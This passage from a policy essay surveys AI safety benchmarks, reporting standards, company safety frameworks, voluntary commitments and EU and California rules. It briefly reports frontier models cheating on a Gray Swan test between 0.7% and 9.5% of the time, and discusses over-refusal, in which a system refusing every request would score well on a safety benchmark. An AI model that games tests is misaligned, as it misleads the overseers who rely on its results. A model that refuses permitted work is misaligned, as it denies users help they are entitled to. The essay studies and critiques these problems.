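A low rate of unsafe answers also does not show that a chatbot is useful. A system that refused every request would never give an unsafe answer, so AILuminate's formula would rate it Excellent. The rule against tuning a system to refuse certain topics discourages companies from exploiting this, but the score does not measure unnecessary refusals. *Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, pairs each of over 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and unnecessary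 refusals.

MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses, but a good result does not establish that a system is safe.

### DualChem, a test by two partners

In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre. Experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could serve a good or a harmful purpose. For example, a medical researcher or somebody trying to make a toxin might ask how to synthesise a protein.

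Scale tested about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best models about 67%. The models often judged the seriousness of a question differently from the experts. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use.

That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because many dual-use questions deserve an answer. More worryingly, Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. These are Scale's own figures, so an independent test of the same models would make them more convincing.

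DualChem comes closer than AILuminate to measuring a dangerous ability. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, but only an uplift study with real novices would measure that directly.

Scale and CAISSI developed DualChem under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a company and a government agency do research together. The government chose chemistry as the subject. CAISSI's involvement gives the benchmark some official weight, but it is not a consensus standard, because no other developer, university or country had to approve the questions or the scoring. Scale also hopes to build similar tests in other subjects for the government, which gives it a commercial reason to present DualChem as a success.

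The partners kept the questions private, which is much easier for two organisations than for more than 50. Having only two partners did not necessarily make the work quick, since their partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared.

### What later audits found

Experts wrote or reviewed many of the benchmarks that later turned out to have serious faults. In the broadest survey, *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and checked whether each one measured what its creators claimed. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers had defined the ability being measured, chosen the tasks and scored the answers. Peer review at those conferences had not caught these problems.

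SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, is a detailed example of such a fault. Software tests decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after professional developers had screened the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Because the audit targeted suspicious problems, the percentage does not apply to all 500, but 82 problems are still 16% of the full set. A model could easily take a small lead on this benchmark because it happened to write its solutions in the form the tests expected. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

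Even a mathematics benchmark, where each problem usually has one right answer, can contain many errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, although professional mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems. The hardest problems are especially prone to errors, because few people can check the solutions, and when current models fail to match a wrong answer in the key, the problem can simply seem too hard for them.

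In both cases, people found many of the faults only after models had attempted the problems. If the best models all fail a question, or keep giving the same "wrong" answer, somebody should check the question. A working group should therefore plan to audit its benchmark after release, using evidence that could not have existed when the questions were written.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attempts to rate benchmarks more systematically. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. The risk of each failure is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either. For example, the paper assigns a severity of 0.8 to the danger that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3,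 so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

AILuminate had the highest average score of 26 benchmarks, at 74 out of 100. The trial version scored 41. Most of the improvement came from precautions that keep the test useful for longer and make its results more accurate and consistent. The score for comprehensiveness, which reflects whether the test covers what its users will think it covers, rose only from 48 to 51.

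A high score here is weaker support for AILuminate than it looks, because several people worked on both projects and the rating system grew out of a questionnaire that MLCommons had used for AILuminate itself. The score partly shows that the group followed its own checklist. The ratings are also subjective, and five of the researchers agreed only moderately when they separately rated another benchmark. The low score for comprehensiveness is more credible, because researchers with ties to AILuminate had little motive to exaggerate its weaknesses.

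### Which parts need a committee?

Hazard definitions benefit most from a large and varied group. They involve value judgements, such as whether a chatbot may write erotica or how much it may tell a teenager about self-harm, and a grade will have little authority if one company made those judgements alone. Consensus also works well for scoring rules, because companies are more likely to accept a bad grade if they agreed to the formula before seeing the results. The group can also agree on security rules, including who may see the questions, when to replace them, and what happens to a company that trains on them.

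An open working group cannot keep its test questions secret from its own members, some of whom work for the companies whose models it will test. MLCommons dealt with this by having its members agree on the hazards and then paying suppliers to write the prompts. In chemistry and biology, there is another reason to keep the team small, because a detailed question about a weapon can itself help somebody make one, and few people know enough to write it well.

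Small teams can also keep up with new models more easily. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including tests of chemical and biological risk. Its first results cover models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one test, the best Anthropic and OpenAI models cheated between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. But Gray Swan alone decides what counts as cheating. It also does private work for the laboratories it ranks, though it pays for the public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest.

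Secrecy makes all of these tests harder to audit. Outsiders found or confirmed many faults in older benchmarks because they could read the questions, but nobody outside MLCommons can inspect AILuminate's official prompts or its evaluators. MLCommons could give a few independent auditors confidential access to the prompts and to a random sample of the evaluators' verdicts. The auditors would publish the rates of false alarms and missed unsafe answers for each hazard without revealing the prompts.

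## Do developers follow standards that nobody enforces?

Developers follow parts of voluntary standards in their documents, but there is little evidence so far that such a standard has changed how a frontier developer tests or releases its models. A developer can "follow" a standard by saying that it does, by having documents that match the text, or by changing its behavior because of the text.

If a standard asks evaluators to publish a confidence interval with every score, a company could endorse the clause in a press release, print the intervals in its next model report, or spend another week rerunning a test because its staff found an interval too wide to be useful. Anyone can check the press release and the report, but outsiders rarely see the decision to rerun a test, so most of the evidence concerns statements and documents. Even a perfect match between a document and a standard may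 mean only that the company already worked that way.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for what developers should publish about dangerous-capability tests. It applies to model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, but not uplift studies or red teaming.

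The eight authors came from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI, and Stanford, or worked independently. They began with a checklist one of them had already written. The three lead authors extended it separately, merged their versions, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The experts did not vote, and no standards body approved the text, so STREAM is a best practice document. An employee's comments on the draft did not commit their company to following it.

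STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability? |
| Test design and grading | 9 | How many questions did the test have? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score, and how many runs produced it? |
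| Comparison with people | 5 | How well did human experts do, and who were they? |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion? |

At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when a model does. Similarly, some apply only to tests with a human comparison and others only to tests without one.

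A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and no points otherwise. For example, to get half a point for the number of questions, the developer must state how many the model answered. If those questions came from a longer test, the developer must also state that test's length and explain how it chose the subset to get a full point. The information has to be in the model report itself, because readers may never look for human scores that are in someone else's paper.

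Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker, but they have to confirm that an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen those details, and include a statement from that body. This is a good compromise, because developers could otherwise cite security to excuse almost any gap.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM scores only how developers report their tests. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if the report gave readers enough information to see that it was bad. So a high score is not evidence that a model is safe, or even that the developer tested it well.

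### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers published their reports in spring 2025, before the STREAM standard came out, so the scores cannot show whether anyone follows it. The scores are also probably higher than is typical for the industry, because the researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed available. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, though they published their reasoning and let the companies respond before finalizing the scores.

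The Opus 4 report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any single test, and the Gemini report no more than five of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. So the level of detail varied within a report as well as between companies.

The researchers also took the best reporting they found on each criterion across the three documents. Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight. A developer could improve its reporting a great deal by copying its competitors, which suggests that many of the gaps come from habit and not from secrecy or cost. No company met the other seven criteria even partly, so those gaps are harder to explain by habit. None of the reports gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence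 would have changed its conclusion.

These omissions can change what a reader believes. OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on virology questions that required picking one correct answer, and both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the easier format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but OpenAI did not warn readers in the report that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

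Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and came close on the rest. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, a biosecurity official would draw very different conclusions from learning that a model performs about as well as an expert than from learning that it beats last year's model.

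A fair test of STREAM's influence would need later reports from the same companies. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed anyway, so an improvement after August 2025 would not by itself be evidence that STREAM worked. For comparison, researchers could also score the reports' cyber security sections, which STREAM does not yet cover. STREAM would be a plausible cause if the chemical and biological sections improved much more than the cyber security sections, but probably not if both improved equally.

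### Missing details across thousands of models

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check what information came with each result. This approach let them cover more results, but in less depth. (The lead author is not the Ghosh who led the AILuminate paper.)

The first check was whether another evaluator could repeat the test. To do so, they need to know at least the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring it, 96.5% lacked at least one of the necessary settings. Tests of AI agents also need a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, which was missing in every case.

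Developers supplied fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. In the 180 cases where the database held results from both for the same model and benchmark, third parties had supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers had supplied none.

The second check was whether readers could learn what a benchmark measures, its purpose and its limitations. The median benchmark provided 10.7% of the recommended information. Scores were almost always included, but most of the context needed to interpret them was missing.

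Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. That matters because results often differ when someone else runs the test. The study flagged any two scores that differed by more than 5%. Of the 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 contained a flagged difference. The rate was much lower, at 7.2%, across all model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties.

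These figures describe a database, and some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software never read. That could explain part of the gap between developers and third parties, because many third-party results come directly from evaluation software that records its own settings. The researchers also wrote the checklist themselves, so a developer that left a field blank had not broken a promise. Still, data collection alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall this large. Anyone who publishes a method standard for evaluations should assume that most current results would fail its reporting rules.

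### What company safety policies have in common

Frontier developers' safety policies show that companies can converge without a formal standard. METR compared the 12 published policies in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
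| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards and some oversight, but a third set no conditions for halting development.

No standards body wrote a template for these policies, but they owe much of their similarity to a published example and a public promise to governments. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. The Seoul text asked them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain what they would do when a model reached one, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those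 thresholds.

Even so, many signatories did not take the minimum step of publishing a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese companies.

METR's table counts both Microsoft and xAI as having capability thresholds, but the thresholds differ greatly. Microsoft's are qualitative, which it says gives it flexibility. xAI's are numerical, but it says only that it "may utilize" them, which commits it to almost nothing.

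### Where the policies depart from formal standards

General standards for risk management existed long before frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with such standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, along with its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, and standards on product safety.

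Under these standards, an organisation identifies its risks. It then estimates how likely and how severe each one is, compares the estimate with criteria it set in advance, and reduces any risk that is too high. The companies mostly compare a model's abilities with a threshold instead. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

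A model's abilities are only part of the risk it poses. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that cross this threshold. If one lets a few vetted laboratories use its model, while the other releases its model to the public with safeguards that are easy to remove, the second release is far more likely to contribute to an attack. Under ISO 31000, each company would have to estimate that likelihood and explain why it was acceptable. Companies have a reasonable excuse for not estimating it, because nobody has good data on how often an AI model would turn a would-be attacker into a successful one. But Ziosi and colleagues found that the policies often don't even explain why a threshold is set where it is.

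The policies also tend to be vague about whether the people responsible for safety will have enough staff and money. They usually describe how the company will update the policy, but the standards also require the company to keep checking that the whole system is adequate and effective.

In other respects, the companies are ahead of the standards. Some of their policies include outside testing of models and channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards rarely cover, so departing from a formal standard is sometimes an improvement. But Ziosi and colleagues concluded in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that emerging safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it.

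### How much the policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 policies on 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so here too the companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

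The overall percentages are limited evidence against the companies. The researchers call the criteria aspirational, and no company had agreed to meet them. The researchers also work for SaferAI, which helped to develop the criteria and to write the policy of G42, the AI company that came third. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its score applies to the old version.

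Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to show that a company broke a commitment. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors' models, so they could all lower their standards together without violating their policies.

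Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the policies, and they warn that a careful company with a thin document may score badly while a careless one with a detailed document scores well. A company's score may change considerably when its other safety practices also count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that does consider those practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

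### Promises and conduct

The most systematic attempt to check AI companies' actions against their promises covers the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. These were political promises rather than a standard, but they were equally unenforceable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

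The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 companies scored zero on this.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have acted, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 develop models that produce them, so several got full marks for a commitment that did not apply to them.

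Vague promises were another difficulty. The companies had agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, and the researchers had to decide what counted as doing so. Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. Since two careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, the companies could also reasonably have disagreed about what they had promised.

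The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The Forum publishes guidance on this kind of commitment, so membership may have helped. But its members were also the largest and most closely watched developers, with more staff to write documents and more to lose from criticism, so they might have scored just as well without the Forum. This self-selection problem affects almost every study of voluntary programmes, because the organisations that join differ from those that do not.

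Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything, since they had no scores from before the companies signed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one. These reports would be more useful if the companies also said which actions were new.

In a few cases, a company has not followed its own policy. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed in its safety policy to sharing evaluation results. A draft of that policy had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, left out those thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But outsiders noticed only because the draft had been specific, which gives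 companies an incentive to be vague.

### What happened in older fields

Other industries have used voluntary programmes long enough for researchers to measure companies' conduct. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the chemical industry adopted in the 1980s after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association made participation a condition of membership, but at first it did not require outside audits or punish members that fell short.

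Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic releases that American law requires plants to report. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied plants in the years before the programme required outside certification, and tried to correct for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. They found that participating plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

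These studies looked at change over time, which matters because a single survey can mislead. Suppose companies that join a programme follow 60% of its recommendations beforehand and 70% five years later, while those that stay out go from 20% to 40%. A survey in the fifth year would show members far ahead, at 70% to 40%, and the programme could claim success even though outsiders had improved by twice as many percentage points. The figures for the Frontier Model Forum come from a survey of this kind.

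ISO 14001, a standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, has a somewhat better record. It prescribes a process, as the AI management standards do, and sets no limit on pollution. But companies must pass an outside audit to be certified, and some large buyers, including Ford and General Motors, required their suppliers to get certified. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that certified American facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for their earlier records and for self-selection. Other studies have found weaker effects or none.

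The closest parallel to STREAM is CONSORT, a checklist for reporting medical trials, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent. A Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) found that trial reports were generally more complete in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that did not, for example in explaining how researchers concealed the allocation of patients to treatments. But many reports in endorsing journals still left out basic information, and few of the underlying studies had adjusted for other differences between the journals. Better journals may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to attract careful authors. The review also measured only reporting, so it does not show that researchers ran better trials.

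The more successful programmes seem to differ from early Responsible Care in having outside checks and some consequence for ignoring the standard. For ISO 14001, the auditor could refuse a certificate and the buyer could choose another supplier. A journal editor can return a paper until it includes the missing details. These three cases differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

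### Which of these conditions AI developers face

Developers are beginning to commit to outside audits. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, G42 committed to an annual external audit of whether it follows its policy. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they had worked. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the policy as a whole. The White House accord of September 2026 adds a promise to hire external auditors. An auditor who only reads a company's documents would miss deliberate deception. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, which were legally required.

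Penalties are weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers design their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and can revise them alone, and that there is no forum where they must justify a safety decision. It also argues that competition makes this worse, since safety costs money and a rival can save by spending less on it. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published policy, but that fine enforces a legal duty, and voluntary standards carry no comparable penalty.

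Pressure from buyers is the hardest condition to assess because none of the AI studies measured whether customers ask companies to comply with safety standards. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. This hints that the market rewards information about capabilities more than evidence of safety testing.

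Model reports also have no equivalent of a journal editor. Machine learning conferences have widely adopted checklists for reproducible research, as McCaslin and colleagues note, but a conference can require authors to complete one. A developer publishes its own report on its own website, on the day it chooses. A large customer, such as a government department or a bank, could partly fill the editor's role by adding a clause to its contracts:

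> Before the contract begins, the supplier shall provide a report that meets every applicable STREAM criterion, or explain in writing why it does not meet a particular one.

A supplier with a good reason to withhold something could meet the clause by explaining why. The customer would still need someone who can judge the explanations, and the clause would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

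The effects of voluntary standards are harder to measure in AI than in older fields. Thousands of chemical plants report their emissions, which lets researchers look for small effects, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies. If three of them improved after adopting a standard, researchers could not rule out coincidence. Pollution is also continuous and measurable in kilograms, whereas the worst harms from frontier AI would be rare, and a company could take serious risks for years without an accident. AI companies also rewrite their policies so often that researchers might not have time to measure the effect of one version before the next replaced it.

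King and Lenox could test a voluntary programme only because a law required both members and non-members to report the same figures. AI has no such common record. Developers could start one voluntarily by reporting a few facts about each model in the same form, such as how long outside evaluators had access to it, which tests the developer ran before release, and how many known problems remained unfixed at release. But the companies with the worst figures would have the most reason not to take part.

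## What happens to a voluntary standard when binding rules arrive?

A voluntary standard can gain legal weight without any change to its text. Legislators may accept it as a way to comply with the law, customers may write it into contracts, and judges may use it to decide whether a company was careful. Developers then have a reason to follow a standard they could previously ignore. Sometimes the rules come before the standard. Several American arrangements now call for outside auditors, although nobody has settled what those auditors should check.

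### Five routes to legal force

Suppose a working group has published a clause telling evaluators to report a confidence interval with every score. The clause could gain force in five ways:

| Route | What gives the clause force | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | The EU cites the standard in its Official Journal | It has to prove compliance some other way |
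| Reference in a statute | A legislature tells companies to follow or address the standard | A penalty, if the statute demands compliance |
| Procurement | A public buyer makes it a condition of bidding | Losing the sale |
| Contract | A supplier promises a customer to follow it | Damages, or the end of the contract |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court compares the company's conduct with it | Losing a negligence case |

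The presumption of conformity leaves a harmonised standard optional, but a company that chooses another method has to explain more about how it complies. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over stone that had damaged an Irish building, the EU's highest court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse two non-profit groups access to four such standards, mostly on toy safety. That reasoning could make it harder to charge people for reading the AI standards.

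Statutes can refer to voluntary standards in strong or weak terms, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses weak ones. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces a later California act, the 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could describe a very modest approach and still comply. But the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary standard becomes binding on any company that includes it in its framework.

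According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer can satisfy Illinois's new AI law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a state agency has designated as substantially equivalent. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become a way to meet a legal duty in Illinois.

Procurement can make a voluntary standard binding without new legislation. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a certificate from Cyber Essentials, an otherwise voluntary security scheme. A private customer can write the same kind of requirement into a contract, although usually only that customer can enforce it.

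Courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same logic, a developer that followed a common AI standard would have a better defence than one that ignored it, but could still lose if the standard left out an obvious precaution.

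### How much protection should an audit give?

California's bill on AI auditors, SB 813, became law in September 2026 after several rewrites. The legislature spent more than a year deciding how much a good audit should help a company in court, for example if a customer sues the developer after an AI agent with a safety certificate empties her bank account.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body, designated by the attorney general, had certified. Another early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the customer could have overcome that presumption with evidence.

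The final law is much weaker. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" her case. The developer can show the court the audit report, and she can reply that the auditor tested an older model or never looked at payments.

The final version is better for people whom AI systems harm. Immunity would have left them to bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes and given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. But developers now gain less from an audit, and the law does not require one.

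### The EU Code of Practice

From August 2025, the EU's AI Act required companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Legislators left the details of what a good evaluation looks like to a voluntary Code of Practice, due by 2 May 2025.

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, invited participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first full meeting two months later. Nearly 1,000 took part, including developers, businesses that use their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups:

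- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, including through evaluations
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- risk management and governance inside companies.

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Marta Ziosi, who has compared companies' safety policies with formal risk standards, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment.

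The chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft, and participants commented in meetings or in writing within two weeks. An opening consultation drew about 430 submissions, and two later surveys drew 354 and 336 responses. Participants did not vote on the text, so no single interest group could block a clause, but everyone depended on how the chairs weighed hundreds of conflicting comments.

Access to the chairs was unequal. The AI Office gave model providers their own workshops with them, starting on 23 October 2024, because it considered providers the Code's main addressees. By March 2025 a fourth round of these workshops was on the calendar, while the chairs were still planning extra ones for civil society and downstream businesses. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the providers had privileged access. The chairs had good reason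 to ask providers what was feasible, but they could have offered the other participants as many meetings.

### What changed between the drafts

| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Broad measures, with many details left open |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed measures, with performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
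| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments, ten of them only for models with systemic risk |

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the third draft has a simpler structure because of feedback on the second. The final text reduced the safety commitments from 16 to ten, but that drop overstates the concession because the drafters moved some of the material instead of deleting it. For example, outside assessment had its own commitment in the third draft and became part of the rules on evaluation in the final text.

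A change to the list of risks was more substantial. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Four risks remained compulsory in the third draft and the final text: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Civil society groups objected that the Code now neglected fundamental rights, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. The narrower list probably helps evaluators, since frontier tests are most developed for these four risks. But it also removed the requirement to assess a harm that already affects people.

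Copyright holders thought the Code's copyright chapter was too weak. Meta thought the Code as a whole was too strict, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The final text was almost ten weeks late and left companies only 23 days before their duties began. But the group finished it in just over nine months, while the committee writing the EU's high-risk standards missed its deadline by so much that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The group was probably faster partly because its chairs had the power to settle the wording. The fixed legal date may also have helped, because missing it would have left companies with vague duties and no agreed way to meet them.

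### What the safety chapter demands of an evaluation

The Code's safety and security chapter requires rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For example, a developer might test whether its model can break into a company's computer network.

Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. If a model got into a network because someone had left the password in a file, its success is poor evidence of hacking skill. External validity means the result is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. A model that can enter a simulated network with no defenders might fail against a real security team. Reproducibility means the same inputs, software and conditions give consistent results.

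A developer may have to trade one quality against another. A small simulated network is easy to rebuild, which helps other teams reproduce the result, but it is less realistic than a large network with staff who respond to the attack. The Code lists the qualities, and the developer decides how to balance them.

Developers must also work hard enough at elicitation to match what a malicious user could realistically get from the model. They need independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could be tempted to search half-heartedly.

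Other voluntary texts can still matter under the Code. A developer could cite NIST's draft on benchmark tests or the International Network's guidance as evidence that its methods were rigorous. A developer that ignored both might have to explain why its own approach was as good. Guidance can thus gain legal weight without any legislator mentioning it. However, the Network's first text omits the kinds of test that a developer most needs for the Code's four risks.

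### Signatures and enforcement

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until such a standard exists, but only following the standard gives a company the presumption of conformity.

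For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

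The Commission can compare a company's claims about its tests with internal documents, and can run its own tests if the documents are unconvincing. Outside researchers who study voluntary commitments can rarely do either. These powers make it much riskier for a signatory to treat the Code as a public relations exercise.

There is little public evidence so far that the Code has improved published evaluations, and its rules make such evidence hard to find. Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore run much better tests than before without outsiders noticing.

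Published results remain incomplete. Nearly all the results in the *Evaluation Cards* database lacked details needed to repeat the test, though most of the models tested fall outside the Code's safety chapter. If frontier developers' reports improve, researchers will struggle to tell whether the Code was the cause, because California began requiring public reports from the same companies in January 2026.

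### Auditors without criteria in Illinois

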